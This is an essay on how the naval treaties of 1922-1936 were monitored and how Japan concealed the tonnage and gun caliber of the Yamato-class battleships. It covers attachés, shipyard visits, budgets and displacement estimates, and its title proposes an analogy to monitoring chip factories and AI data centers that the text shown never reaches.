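# Visibility of battleship construction, Japan's concealment of the Yamato class, and the monitoring of chip factories and AI data centers

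## What the naval treaties limited and how compliance was checked

Between 1922 and 1936 the five principal naval powers (the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy) limited their battleships by treaty, without inspectors. Each government declared its ships to the others and otherwise relied on what it could learn from its officers abroad, the foreign press and published budgets. Japan left the system at the end of 1936 and in 1937 began building the Yamato class, whose *Yamato* and *Musashi* were the largest battleships ever completed. Other navies knew that Japan was building them but misjudged their weight and guns for years. Governments now face a comparable problem with AI data centers and the factories that make advanced chips, which are also large construction projects that a rival may want to measure from outside.

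### Ships, tons and shipyards

The treaties dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (a faster type, usually with thinner armor). The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), which the five powers signed at Washington on 6 February 1922, defined a capital ship as any future warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a caliber (bore width) of more than 8 inches. The State Department published the text in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

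Displacement is the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. It changes with every load of oil and shells, so the negotiators had to choose one loading condition for the limits. They chose standard displacement, the weight of a ship that was complete, manned, armed and stocked for war but carried no fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). It was counted in long tons of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms. Leaving out fuel was a compromise between navies that had to cross oceans and navies that did not. If fuel had counted, an American ship with tanks large enough for the Pacific would have had to give up more guns or armor than an Italian ship that stayed near home. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, no ship was ever in this condition. Designers therefore had to calculate standard displacement, and nobody could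 determine it by watching a ship at sea.

A shipyard begins a hull by laying the keel, the long structural member that runs along the bottom, and the treaties treated this as the formal start of a ship's construction. The yard then builds the hull either on a slipway, a slope from which it launches the hull, or in a building dock, a dry dock that it floods until the hull floats. *Yamato* floated in its dock at Kure, but the yard at Nagasaki built *Musashi* on a slipway and had to launch it, in 1940. The launch set world records, according to Far Outliers' *Problems of Building the World's Largest Battleships* (2014), which paraphrases an account by Masataka Chihaya.

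Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies, did much of the monitoring by openly collecting information on the host country's navy with its permission. In a letter of 13 May 1936, reproduced by History Commons, the intelligence division of the British Admiralty proposed to a Captain Fujita that only the Japanese attaché or his senior accredited assistant should make visits that involved examining ships, a restriction Japan already applied to British officers. Either side could limit the other's access in this way. Monitoring was also limited by staff and money. The US Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI), which got most of its reporting from attachés, shrank from more than 300 people in 1918 to 42 by 1920, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security forum. Funds for attachés were so small that officers often needed personal wealth to get the post.

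### The Washington limits

The Washington Treaty limited both individual ships and whole fleets. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons standard displacement or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty capped total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. This gave the three largest navies a 5-5-3 ratio, which the Japanese navy resented from the start.

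The treaty also imposed a building holiday, under which no power could lay down a capital ship until ten years after 12 November 1921. The exceptions were two new British ships and some French and Italian replacements, and the United States could finish two ships already under construction. After the holiday, a power could replace a ship once it was twenty years old. The treaty also named every capital ship that each power could keep, including ten for Japan.

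An outsider could check many of the treaty limits by counting ships. An eleventh Japanese battleship would have been a breach whatever it weighed, and so would laying an unscheduled keel in 1925. Counting could not check the limits of 35,000 tons on displacement and 16 inches on gun caliber, which depended on measurements that the builder held.

For those the treaty relied on declarations. Each power had to report promptly to the others:

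- the names of the ships it meant to replace and the date on which its government authorized the replacements;
- the date of each keel-laying;
- the standard displacement and main dimensions of each new ship, namely its length at the waterline, its beam (width) and its mean draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline;
- the date of completion, with the displacement and dimensions over again as they stood on that date.

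This list does not include guns. The powers limited the caliber of a capital ship's guns but did not require one another to declare it.

The treaties also did not provide for inspection. The detailed scrapping rules listed what had to come out of a condemned ship (the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the fire-control instruments, the ammunition, and either the side armor or the engines) and set deadlines in months, but they gave no other power the right to observe the work. The treaty had no clause on shipyard visits and set up no body to receive complaints. If a power thought that changed circumstances had affected its security, it could ask for a conference. The omission of inspection was deliberate enough that Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, could later count among the naval treaties' merits that they involved "no invasion of the sovereign rights" of the members.

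### What the 1930 treaty added

The next treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text on the naval reference site NavWeaps), was signed in London on 22 April 1930 and prolonged the holiday. The five powers agreed to lay no capital-ship keels from 1931 through 1936, though France and Italy could still build the ships they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929. Britain, the United States and Japan also agreed to dispose of nine older capital ships between them and to extend tonnage limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. For these smaller warships, each power had to report the keel date, displacement, dimensions and caliber of the largest gun within a month of laying the ship down. Reports on capital ships still followed the Washington list, which did not include guns.

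Cruisers are the closest thing to a test of the declarations, and the results were poor. Japan declared its *Nachi* and *Atago* classes, laid down in the 1920s, at the Washington Treaty's cruiser limit of 10,000 tons. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation* (Hall, 1982), an Oxford thesis based on British and American archives, notes that they reportedly displaced some 3,000 tons more. Naval Gazing calls a later Japanese class, the *Mogami*, probably the worst violator of the tonnage rules and says that cheating was extensive. A treaty member that suspected cheating could raise it through diplomats, and the accused government could repeat its declared figure.

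### Japan's withdrawal and the treaty of 1936

The Washington Treaty was to run at least until 31 December 1936. Any one of the five powers could end it for all of them on that date by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. The same day, Hull (1934) stressed in *Statement of the Secretary of State* that all the treaty's provisions remained in force until the end of 1936. The 1930 treaty, by its own terms, also expired on 31 December 1936, so the limits on the size of Japanese battleships and the ban on starting new ones lapsed together.

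In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan's ambassador in Washington said his government wanted to abolish the ratio system and could not accept the treaty continuing. He added that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". At the London conference that followed, the Japanese delegation asked for the same upper limit on every navy's total. The American delegation refused. Its leader, Norman Davis, argued to the US Senate's foreign relations committee that the powers had different needs and vulnerabilities, so equal fleets would have given Japan naval superiority (Davis, 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). Japan walked out on 15 January 1936.

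The other powers carried on without Japan. The United States, France, Britain and most of the British Empire signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. Italy stayed out until December 1938 because of the League of Nations sanctions against it over Abyssinia. The new treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage, which only Britain and the United States were willing to renew, but kept limits on individual ships. Under the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, a capital ship could still not exceed 35,000 tons, and the maximum gun fell from 16 inches to 14. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had not agreed to the lower one by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit went back up. The Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941* devote a chapter to the refusal.

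The treaty's reporting requirements were much more thorough. In the first four months of every year, each member had to send the others its annual building program, with the number of ships in each category and the caliber of each ship's largest gun. A member could not lay a keel until four months after all the others had received the ship's details: standard displacement, length, beam, draught, horsepower, speed, type of machinery and fuel, and the number and caliber of all guns of 3 inches and above. An important change to the design restarted the four months. Members also had to report when they laid a keel, when they completed a ship, and every January.

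From 1937, members had to declare a battleship's guns before construction started. The declarations still came entirely from the government building the ship. They traveled through embassies, and the recipients had to keep them confidential until the sender published them. The treaty required more detail than before but again provided for no visits to check it.

Britain invited Japan to join anyway. According to Hall, the Japanese government decided that the one benefit of membership, advance notice of what the others were building, was not worth having to announce its own ships. The treaty came into force on 29 July 1937 without Japan.

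### The legal status of the Yamato class

The navy yard at Kure laid *Yamato*'s keel in its dry dock on 4 November 1937 (Weapons and Warfare, 2020). The Washington and 1930 limits had stopped binding Japan ten months earlier, and Japan had never accepted those of 1936. *Yamato* displaced nearly twice the old maximum and carried 46-centimeter (18.1-inch) guns. Neither its size nor its guns broke any treaty in force for Japan, and Japan had no duty to tell anyone about them.

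This verdict would change if Hall's thesis were right about when the keel was laid. The thesis puts it nearly eighteen months before May 1936, around the end of 1934, when Japan could not lawfully have laid down a battleship of any size. That date does not fit the rest of the record. According to Navypedia, a warship reference site, the final design was ready only in March 1937, and no yard could have been more than two years into building a ship without a final design. Late 1934 does fit the start of official design work.

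That work began while the limits still applied. Warship Projects, a specialist hobby site, draws on the papers of the designer Yuzuru Hiraga. Its *Yamato class genesis* (2018) dates studies of 46-centimeter guns and their mountings to April 1934, and two sketches of complete ships, of 50,000 and 67,000 tons, to July. In October the Naval General Staff, which set the Japanese navy's requirements, ordered a design with at least eight 46-centimeter guns. The order came about two months before Saito's assurance about naval aggrandisement. Navypedia counts 24 designs from 1934 and 1935, the smallest 14,000 tons over the limit. These are secondary accounts, but they agree on the timing, and NavWeaps dates the debate over the gun's barrel length to the same two years.

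These plans did not breach the treaties either. Article V of the Washington Treaty forbade the powers to acquire or build a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons, and Article VI limited the size of a ship's guns. Neither article mentions design. American Heritage calls the plans a violation of the spirit of the treaties, which seems fair, especially given what the ambassador was saying in Washington. But a government could prepare for the end of the limits, even making detailed drawings, without having to tell the other powers.

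### Why the size still mattered to the others

The powers that stayed in the system had promised to keep their own battleships to 35,000 tons until the end of 1942. A larger Japanese ship might defeat anything they were allowed to build. It would also give them a lawful ground for building bigger ships themselves, since the treaty's escalator clause let them exceed the limits if an outside power did so. Washington, London and Paris therefore needed to know the weight and guns of any battleship Japan laid down, and Japan no longer had to declare either. Hall judges that the arrangements for exchanging information were a real improvement as long as every naval power accepted them, but that secret building by a single outsider would make the treaty worthless.

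Japan could not match the United States in numbers of battleships, so its planners wanted each ship to be larger and more powerful than its American counterpart. American battleships had to fit through the locks of the Panama Canal, which limited their beam to about 33 meters. Warship Projects describes how designers under Kikuo Fujimoto, then head of the navy's design department, worked out the largest battleship that could fit through the canal, estimated that it would carry 16-inch guns, and chose 18-inch guns to beat it. Fujimoto assumed that the Americans would respond with 18-inch guns of their own by 1941, so he wanted turret mountings wide enough for Japan to switch to 20-inch guns when they did.

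## Why a battleship under construction was hard to hide

The other naval powers did not have to take Japan's word on whether it was building a battleship. A capital ship was some 700 feet of steel that stood for years in a harbor town, and naval staffs expected to hear about it. Their confidence depended on five premises:

1. Only a few yards in any country had a building way (slipway or building dock) long enough.
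2. The work took three to five years, so an observer who missed the ship once would get another chance.
3. Armor, guns and turret mountings took so long to make that the builder had to order them early, from a handful of specialized plants.
4. The money had to pass through a parliament, which left a public record.
5. The yards stood in ports where foreigners lived, traded and made official visits.

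If all five hold, a rival should learn that a battleship is being built, in which port, and roughly when it will be ready, long before it can fight. They held fairly well for Japan in the 1920s. Some had weakened badly by the time Japan laid *Yamato*'s keel in 1937, but foreign navies still found out about the ship.

### Yards with room for the hull

On 15 February 1937 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported on the Japanese naval and commercial yards that could build ships of more than 1,000 tons, listing each yard's building ways and their lengths. Warshipsresearch's *Shipbuilding, docking and repair facilities at Mitsubishi, Nagasaki, Japan in February 1937* (2024) transcribes the entry for Nagasaki, where Mitsubishi later built *Musashi*, from the US National Archives. Nagasaki had six ways, of 806, 605, 602, 540, 510 and 418 feet.

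To use such a list, an analyst needs the length of a likely ship. The length of the battleship *Kongō*, 704 feet, was easy to find because Shipping Wonders of the World, a popular magazine, printed it along with the ship's tonnage, beam and draught. A new ship of 35,000 tons would hardly be much shorter, so an analyst could roughly rule out any building way under 700 feet. That eliminates five of the six ways at Nagasaki. It also eliminates the yards at Uraga, where the longest way was 600 feet, Uchida (470), Fukinagata (378), Harada (350) and Hashimoto (300), as well as another yard listed by Warshipsresearch, where the longest was also 600 feet. Port Arthur, a Japanese base on the Chinese coast, did only repairs. The only other yard left, also listed by Warshipsresearch, had one way of 1,000 feet and two of 750, one of them unfinished. This reduces the list from nine yards to two, with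 four long ways between them.

The Japanese navy also had its own yards. Four of them built ships, according to a postwar article from the U.S. Naval Institute, an association of American naval officers: Yokosuka, Kure, Sasebo and Maizuru. Yokosuka and Kure did 80 percent of the navy yards' wartime work. Sasebo was too small to build a battleship. Its superintendent told visiting Americans in 1937 that it could build nothing larger than a 5,500-ton cruiser, according to *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), a University of Calgary thesis based on the attachés' reports. That left about four places to watch, including Kure and Nagasaki, where Japan built its two Yamato-class battleships.

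The list had one serious weakness, since a yard can lengthen its ways. *Musashi* was 839 feet long, longer than anything the attaché had recorded at Nagasaki, and Mitsubishi built it on way No. 2, which he had put at 605 feet. An analyst who knew the ship's true length and trusted the list would have ruled out Nagasaki. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *History* dates a gantry crane over No. 2 to 1936, so the yard had been changing for some time. The Navy Minister was already revising plans to rebuild the building dock at Kure in May 1936, as shown by an order in *Kure Navy Technical Headquarters Shipbuilding Department Shipbuilding Dock Improvement* (1936), from JACAR, Japan's online archive of official records. But enlarging a way is also heavy work that people notice. A British assistant naval attaché who came back from Nagasaki in January 1939 thought a very large ship was under construction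 there, partly because of the recent enlargement.

A shipyard also needed a long slipway to be empty before it could start a battleship. Haze Gray's *World Battleships List*, a reference site, records that Japan ordered the battleship *Aki* as a twin of *Satsuma*, whose keel it laid in 1905, and that *Aki* fell behind because no slipway was free. A navy that knew which slipways were occupied could therefore work out the maximum number of battleships a rival could start at once.

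### How long the hull stood there

The attaché allowed three years to build a battleship, two and a half for a cruiser, and a year to eighteen months for a destroyer or submarine. He used these times to work out a yearly capacity for each yard. The capacities look generous. He gave Nagasaki 100,000 tons a year, though only one of its six slipways could hold a battleship.

*Yamato* took just over four years to build, from keel laying in November 1937 to commissioning in December 1941. An American planner who assumed three years would have expected the ship too early, which was a fairly harmless mistake.

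Long building times made battleships harder to hide because observers returned. American officers inspected Sasebo about once a year from 1925 to 1931. A hull that took three years to build would have been there on two or three of those visits, while a yard could lay down and launch a destroyer between visits. Yards could shorten the work only so much by hurrying. During the war with Russia that began in 1904, when foreign governments had stopped selling warships to Japan, Japanese yards finished two 14,000-ton armored cruisers in two years, which the U.S. Naval Institute article treats as an extraordinary feat. They finished one destroyer in three months.

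### Guns and armor

Work on a battleship's guns and armor has to start well before work on the hull, as Japan's 1934 gun studies for *Yamato* did, and some news of it got out. In December 1936 the British ambassador in Tokyo told the American ambassador, Grew, in confidence that the Japanese navy was testing 16-inch and 18-inch guns, probably on specially built monitors (small, slow ships that carry very large guns). Grew passed this on to Washington in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1936), adding that the American naval attaché had no direct information about it.

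This premise was weaker for Japan. When a navy buys steel and fittings abroad, its suppliers know what it has ordered, but foreign firms came to have little to report as Japan made more of its own warship materials. About 30 percent of the materials in the battleship *Haruna*, finished in 1915, came from other countries. By 1920 the Navy Minister was boasting that his new warships were entirely Japanese-built. The large gun and armor plants were at Kure, where the navy would later build *Yamato*.

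Arms buyers had also enjoyed better access than ordinary visitors. In *The Duties of Naval Attaches*, the US Navy's confidential manual for officers going abroad, Bryant (1919) recalls that before the First World War Germany let Russian and Argentine officials go almost anywhere because they were placing orders. A navy with nothing to buy in Japan lacked that advantage.

### The naval budget

American attachés tracked the Japanese fleet largely through its published budgets, which Pyke finds were almost always truthful. The attachés lost firm knowledge only of the Third and Fourth Replenishment Programs, the multi-year building plans that stretched into the Pacific War. The Third, which started in 1937, included *Yamato* and *Musashi*.

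On 15 December 1936, the Navy Minister told party representatives, in explaining the naval budget, that the navy now intended to keep its construction secret because publishing its plans would harm national defense and drag Japan into a building race. Grew nevertheless reported three days later that the budget figures implied about 130 million yen for the new program in the coming fiscal year. Foreigners could still see that a large program existed, but they could no longer break the total down by ship. The navy also hid part of the battleships' cost in the budget for destroyers it did not intend to build.

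The Diet, Japan's parliament, disclosed less each year. In February 1938 the American attaché noted that it was handling many naval questions in closed session and that the transcripts of its open sessions came out late. He suspected censorship. But Pyke also writes that American officers had learned so much from open sources that they wondered whether someone was feeding them the information.

### What attachés could see, and what it cost

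An attaché could ask to visit a yard, and the host could say yes, but the host would expect something in return. Bryant's manual warned that an official request for important information would probably bring a request for the same, and described the basis of exchange as a "quid pro quo". An officer invited to a confidential trial had to get permission from the Director of Naval Intelligence before accepting, if there was time, because the hosts would expect a similar invitation.

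Formal questions produced little information. The manual reprints six questions that an American attaché asked the German navy in April 1907 about how often its ships went into dock and how long repairs lasted. The navy replied five weeks later that ships docked once a year, or more often if conditions required it, and that the length of repairs depended on the work. Bryant advised attachés to learn everything they could about a yard before entering it. One officer needed many hours for his first dockyard inspection but much less time for later ones, when he looked only at what was new.

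This worked well in Japan in the 1920s. The Sasebo visits, which Pyke treats as typical, were mostly relaxed. In 1927 the attaché saw every ship under construction and noted the number and rough size of the dry docks. In 1929 he got close enough to the new cruiser *Haguro* to correct American drawings of its class. A year later the Japanese officer escorting him volunteered the pitch of a new destroyer's propellers. There were exceptions, such as a hurried visit in 1925 when the hosts refused to show the submarines under construction.

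The last open visit to Sasebo took place in February 1931, and the Americans did not inspect it again for almost five years. In 1936 they had to protest to the commander before they could enter some of the workshops, and the attaché reported that he had learned nothing of value. In 1937 the Japanese kept his party away from the building ways and dry docks, and he wrote that he had met similar restrictions at every establishment doing navy work. The Americans had saved little from the open years. In January 1937 the attaché listed what ONI held on Sasebo and marked almost every item incomplete. The only photographs were three views of the harbor from 1908.

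Japan restricted access to its shipyards in stages. *Visit of British Navy Military Official to Mitsubishi Shipyard* (Terakura, 1937), an army ministry notice, gave the British attaché and his assistant permission to visit the Nagasaki yard on 8 April and Mitsubishi's Kobe yard on 14 April, about a year before the Nagasaki yard laid *Musashi*'s keel. Once the big hulls were under construction, foreign naval officers could not enter either yard. The new controls also applied to civilians. In August 1937 an inspector from Lloyd's, whose surveyors check merchant ships, needed the navy's authorization to enter Mitsubishi's Yokohama yard, according to JACAR's *Authorization for Access of Lloyd's Association Inspector to Factory* (1937).

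Reciprocity gave the other powers some leverage, but only while Japan wanted something in return. In 1936 the Admiralty copied Japan's limits on visits. Offering information first did not work either. In the spring of 1937 the British attaché gave the Japanese navy minister a copy of Britain's naval estimates and asked whether Japan would do the same. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reports that he had heard nothing by early June. Each year, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Japan asked the United States to let two Japanese government ships into harbors in Alaska and the Aleutians that were normally closed to foreign commerce. Yet diplomatic papers published by the same office record that Japan refused to let American ships make reciprocal courtesy visits to certain Japanese waters.

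### Residents, reporters and yearbooks

Foreigners remained near the yards after Japan closed them. Passenger trains ran past Kure harbor, and the American consulate at Nagasaki overlooked the harbor there. Bryant's manual told attachés to cultivate consuls, bankers, shipping agents and Standard Oil's local representatives, who often knew more about conditions than the consul did.

Such people were good at noticing that something was happening but poor at describing it. One attaché asked a consul about the fortifications at his port. The consul had seen many objects under canvas go past his office and supposed they were guns, but he did not know how many there were or their caliber.

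Newspapers gathered these scraps and published them for anyone to read. One attaché read or skimmed ten foreign papers a day. In March 1937, seven months before *Yamato*'s keel was laid, a Washington paper printed a rumor from naval circles that Japan's new program included one or two ships of 45,000 tons with 18-inch guns. U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937) reprinted the story, which mentioned that the Japanese press had already denied the rumor.

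Reporters could also force a government to answer a question or be seen avoiding it. In June 1939 Hanson Baldwin of the *New York Times*, who opposed building giant battleships for the US Navy, wanted Japan to state that it was not building any. The Japanese navy ministry would neither confirm nor deny that it was. The paper's Tokyo correspondent heard that some officers had been ready to deny it in writing until the Navy Minister overruled them.

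The British naval yearbooks *Jane's Fighting Ships* and *Brassey's Naval Annual* listed the tonnage, guns and speed of the world's warships, and *Jane's* added photographs and drawings. With a copy, an officer could identify a known ship in a foreign harbor and recognize one that nobody had announced. The books were much less reliable on new ships, because the figures often came from the ship's own navy. Bryant warned that some of the data in *Jane's*, *Brassey's* and the technical press were false, and that governments had occasionally planted false figures to mislead.

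### Did anyone hide one?

No treaty power is known to have built an undeclared capital ship between 1922 and 1936. The nearest case is the battlecruiser *Hiei*, which Japan disarmed and turned into a training ship under the 1930 treaty. Japan later rebuilt it as a fighting ship, and the American attaché reported this in April 1940.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks because, as far as anyone knows, no government tried to hide a battleship in those years, so the observers were never tested. Japan had easier ways to cheat, such as understating the weight of its cruisers, and it could wait for the limits to lapse. Fear of discovery may also have played a part, but nothing in the record shows that it did.

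*Yamato* is a much better test, because Japan went to great lengths to conceal it. Foreign attachés in Tokyo expected new battleships before the yard laid *Yamato*'s keel, and by January 1938, less than three months later, they agreed that Japan was building two. The yard building the second, *Musashi*, didn't lay its keel until March, which suggests the attachés were relying more on the building program and gossip than on anything they had seen in a yard.

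Observers also reported ships that did not exist. In October 1939 the American attaché reported eight capital ships under construction when Japan had two. The 1937 yard list should have made him doubt this, since it showed only four slipways of the right length outside the navy's own yards. Other reports described a class of very large Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns, and a British one included a sketch based on an informant's account from the Yokosuka dockyard. The United States ordered six large cruisers of the *Alaska* class to match them, but Japan had never designed such a ship. Its naval staff then learned about the *Alaska* class and ordered six large cruisers in response, but Japan never laid any of them down. Visibility therefore did more to keep observers from missing a battleship than from reporting one that did not exist.

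### Ships that were easier to miss

Almost none of this argument applies to smaller ships. Every yard on the attaché's list except Port Arthur had room for at least a small destroyer, and 27 Japanese yards built warships during the Second World War, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. Smaller ships were on the ways for months instead of years, and a single ship made little difference to the budget.

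Japan did its best work of the period on destroyers and submarines, yet Pyke finds few American reports on them, and those have little detail. In November 1936 the attaché watched both at a naval review and wrote that if they were as powerful as they looked, "we should beware". No detailed study followed. As late as 1941 William Puleston, a former head of ONI, wrongly suggested in a book that some Japanese destroyers might carry 5.5-inch guns.

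Merchant ships were harder still to classify, because the same hull could serve commercial or naval purposes. A 1934 American report, published by the Office of the Historian, described new Japanese liners built to the navy's requirements: at least 18 knots, long range, deep tanks and positions for guns. Anyone could see such a ship and read its name, but whether to count it as part of the fleet was a matter of judgment.

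During the war the Americans lost track of most of this construction. *Japanese Naval Shipbuilding*, a report by JICPOA, the US intelligence center for the Pacific, explains that captured documents, some of them taken on Iwo Jima, gave the Americans a full list of the Japanese navy's announcements of new ships and conversions since February 1941.

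## Why seeing a hull did not reveal its tonnage or guns

In January 1938, attachés in Tokyo agreed that Japan was building two battleships, but they could not tell how heavy the ships would be or what guns they would have. Another look at the yards would not have settled either question. An observer can count hulls with one good view of each, but working out a ship's weight takes four measurements, two of them under water, and an observer can see the caliber of its guns only at close range, after the yard has fitted them.

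### Calculating a ship's weight

Anyone who knows the volume of a hull below the waterline can calculate the ship's displacement, and so its weight. Naval architects begin with an imaginary rectangular box as long, as wide and as deep as that part of the hull. Because a hull narrows toward its ends and curves in toward the keel, it fills only part of the box. Wärtsilä's *Coefficients of form*, an entry in a marine engine maker's encyclopedia, calls the share it fills the block coefficient. Wärtsilä measures the length between two fixed points near the bow and stern. The naval treaties used the length at the waterline, and so does this formula:

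weight = waterline length × beam × draught × block coefficient × density of seawater

Seawater weighs about 1.025 tonnes per cubic meter. Using dimensions in meters gives the displacement in metric tonnes of 1,000 kg, which are slightly lighter than the long tons used in the treaties.

*Yamato* was 256 meters long and 36.9 meters wide at the waterline and drew 10.4 meters, according to *Yamato class battleships*, a page on a Japanese naval reference site. A box with those dimensions holds about 98,200 cubic meters, or 100,700 tonnes of seawater. The ship weighed 67,123 long tons (68,200 tonnes) on its trials, so its block coefficient, the fraction of the box that the underwater hull filled, was about 0.68.

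A foreign observer could not do that division, because it required the weight he was trying to find. He had to guess the coefficient, which varied a good deal among battleships. By the figures in *Bismarck Technical Characteristics*, the German battleship *Bismarck*, laid down in 1936, filled between 53 and 57 percent of its box, depending on its load. An observer who knew *Yamato*'s exact dimensions but assumed a coefficient like *Bismarck*'s would have estimated about 55,000 tonnes, nearly 13,000 too low. Part of the difference between the two ships' coefficients comes from where the beam is measured. *Yamato*'s coefficient falls to 0.64 if it is calculated with the ship's greatest beam, which *Bismarck vs Yamato 1942* gives as 38.9 meters.

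The trial weight is one of three that *Yamato class battleships* lists: 62,315 long tons (63,300 tonnes) at standard displacement, 67,123 (68,200) on trial with part of the ship's fuel aboard, and 69,990 (71,100) at full load. Other references differ by up to about two thousand tonnes: Navypedia has 63,200 tonnes standard and 72,810 full, and *Bismarck vs Yamato 1942* has 65,027 and 71,110. Depending on the source, *Yamato* was between six and ten thousand tonnes heavier at full load than at standard displacement, a difference of about the weight of a cruiser.

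### What an observer ashore could measure

Length was the easiest dimension to estimate. An observer could compare a hull with its slipway, and a ship at anchor often lay near another whose length was in the yearbooks. The estimate was unlikely to be far off, but it could still be wrong. For example, the American attaché had listed the slipway at Nagasaki as far too short for *Musashi*.

Beam is harder to estimate because an observer can see it only from ahead, behind or above. American recognition sheets from the Pacific War gave the wrong beam even for ships that had been at sea for years. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Nagato Class* (1942) gives the battleship *Nagato* a beam of 95 feet and a standard displacement of 32,720 tons. Those figures describe the ship as Japan built it, before a reconstruction in the 1930s widened it to more than 113 feet and brought it to about 38,500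 tons. The Division's *Mogami Class* (1942) gives the *Mogami* cruisers a beam of just under 60 feet. Warshipsresearch (2017) lists 18 meters (59 feet) as the design figure and 20.2 meters (66 feet) as the actual one.

A ship's draught is hidden under water. Scales painted at the bow and stern show how deep the ship is floating, but an observer has to be close to read them, and the reading means little unless he also knows the load. Reference works still disagree about the standard draught of *Bismarck*. NavWeaps gives 8.70 meters at standard displacement and 10.17 meters loaded for battle, while *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* puts the standard draught 63 centimeters deeper. It also gives the area of the hull at water level as 5,740 square meters, so each extra centimeter of draught added about 59 tonnes. An observer who misjudged the draught by half a meter would have misjudged the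 displacement by some 2,900 tonnes.

A newly launched hull does not reveal the ship's finished tonnage either. It floats high because the yard has yet to install its turrets and much of its other equipment, so its draught shows only its weight at launch.

The fullness of the hull is also hidden once the ship is afloat. A hull on an open slipway shows its underwater shape, and someone with a clear view from the bow could at least have seen whether it was bluff or slender. Kure built *Yamato* in a dock, with the lower hull below ground level, so observers never had even that view.

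### How small errors compound

Suppose an observer underestimates the length of a ship like *Yamato* by 5 percent, its beam by 10 percent and its draught by 15 percent, but gets the block coefficient right. These errors are invented for illustration and don't come from any navy's actual estimate.

| | *Yamato* on trial | Observer's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Waterline length | 256 m | 243.2 m |
| Beam | 36.9 m | 33.2 m |
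| Draught | 10.4 m | 8.8 m |
| Block coefficient | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Weight | 68,200 tonnes | 49,600 tonnes |

The errors multiply, and because 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 is about 0.73, the estimate is about 27 percent too low. Yet each guess looks reasonable. The draught is wrong by about a meter and a half, roughly as much as *Bismarck*'s changed between light and loaded. The beam of 33.2 meters is close to the widest that could pass through the Panama Canal, so it would be a natural guess for anyone who had spent a career looking at American battleships.

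The estimate is this far off only because all three errors are in the same direction. If the observer had overestimated the draught by 15 percent, the errors would have nearly canceled out, leaving an estimate within 2 percent of the truth. But errors about an unusually large ship probably tend to be in the same direction, because people judge an unfamiliar hull against the ones they know. Every battleship that the treaties allowed in the 1920s and early 1930s was much smaller than this one.

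### Why the caliber of the guns stayed unknown

Anyone with binoculars can count a battleship's gun barrels from miles away, but their caliber is much harder to see. *Yamato*'s guns had a bore of 46 centimeters, compared with 40.6 for a 16-inch gun, a difference of about five centimeters on a barrel more than 20 meters long. NavWeaps describes a captured document that confirmed in August 1942 that *Yamato* had nine main guns, but the Americans did not determine the caliber until much later.

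Barrel length did not reveal the diameter of a gun's bore. Gun designers express barrel length as a multiple of the bore, and *Yamato*'s guns were 45 bores long, or 20.7 meters. One rejected design for the ship had smaller, 41-centimeter guns with longer barrels, at 53 bores, or 21.7 meters.

An analyst also could not infer a ship's guns from its size, because designers could use tonnage for guns, armor, speed or range. The design studies for *Yamato* balanced these differently. The smallest that Warship Projects describes, at 50,060 tons, sacrificed speed to carry eight 46-centimeter guns and could reach only 24 knots. Another, at 58,400 tons, had twelve 41-centimeter guns. Even an observer who had measured the larger hull perfectly could reasonably have made the mistake of guessing that it carried the larger guns.

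This left the turrets, which yards fit after launch, and the builder's documents. But the official name of *Yamato*'s gun falsely gave its bore as 40 centimeters. Even a correct sighting could go out of date. The *Mogami* cruisers entered service with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in triple turrets, which the navy replaced with twin 8-inch turrets from 1939. According to Warship Projects, the designers had planned the exchange from the start.

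### Ships heavier than their declared tonnage

Several governments took advantage of how hard it was to check a ship's weight. The ships in the table had an official tonnage that other navies could read, whereas Japan never had to declare *Yamato*'s. Figures are standard displacement in long tons.

| Ship or class | Declared | Actual | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
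| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| *Littorio* class (Italy) | 35,000 | about 41,000 | about 17% |
| *Zara*-class cruisers (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,300–11,700 | 13–17% |
| *Mogami*-class cruisers (Japan) | 8,500 | about 11,000 | about 29% |

Germany was not a party to the Washington Treaty, but in 1935 it agreed with Britain to limit its fleet and began reporting its ships. That November its naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, told the Admiralty that *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* would displace 26,000 tons. According to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025), he also reported a waterline length of 226 meters, a beam of 30 meters, a mean draught of 7.5 meters and 28-centimeter guns. In July 1936 the German navy declared *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, with a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet.

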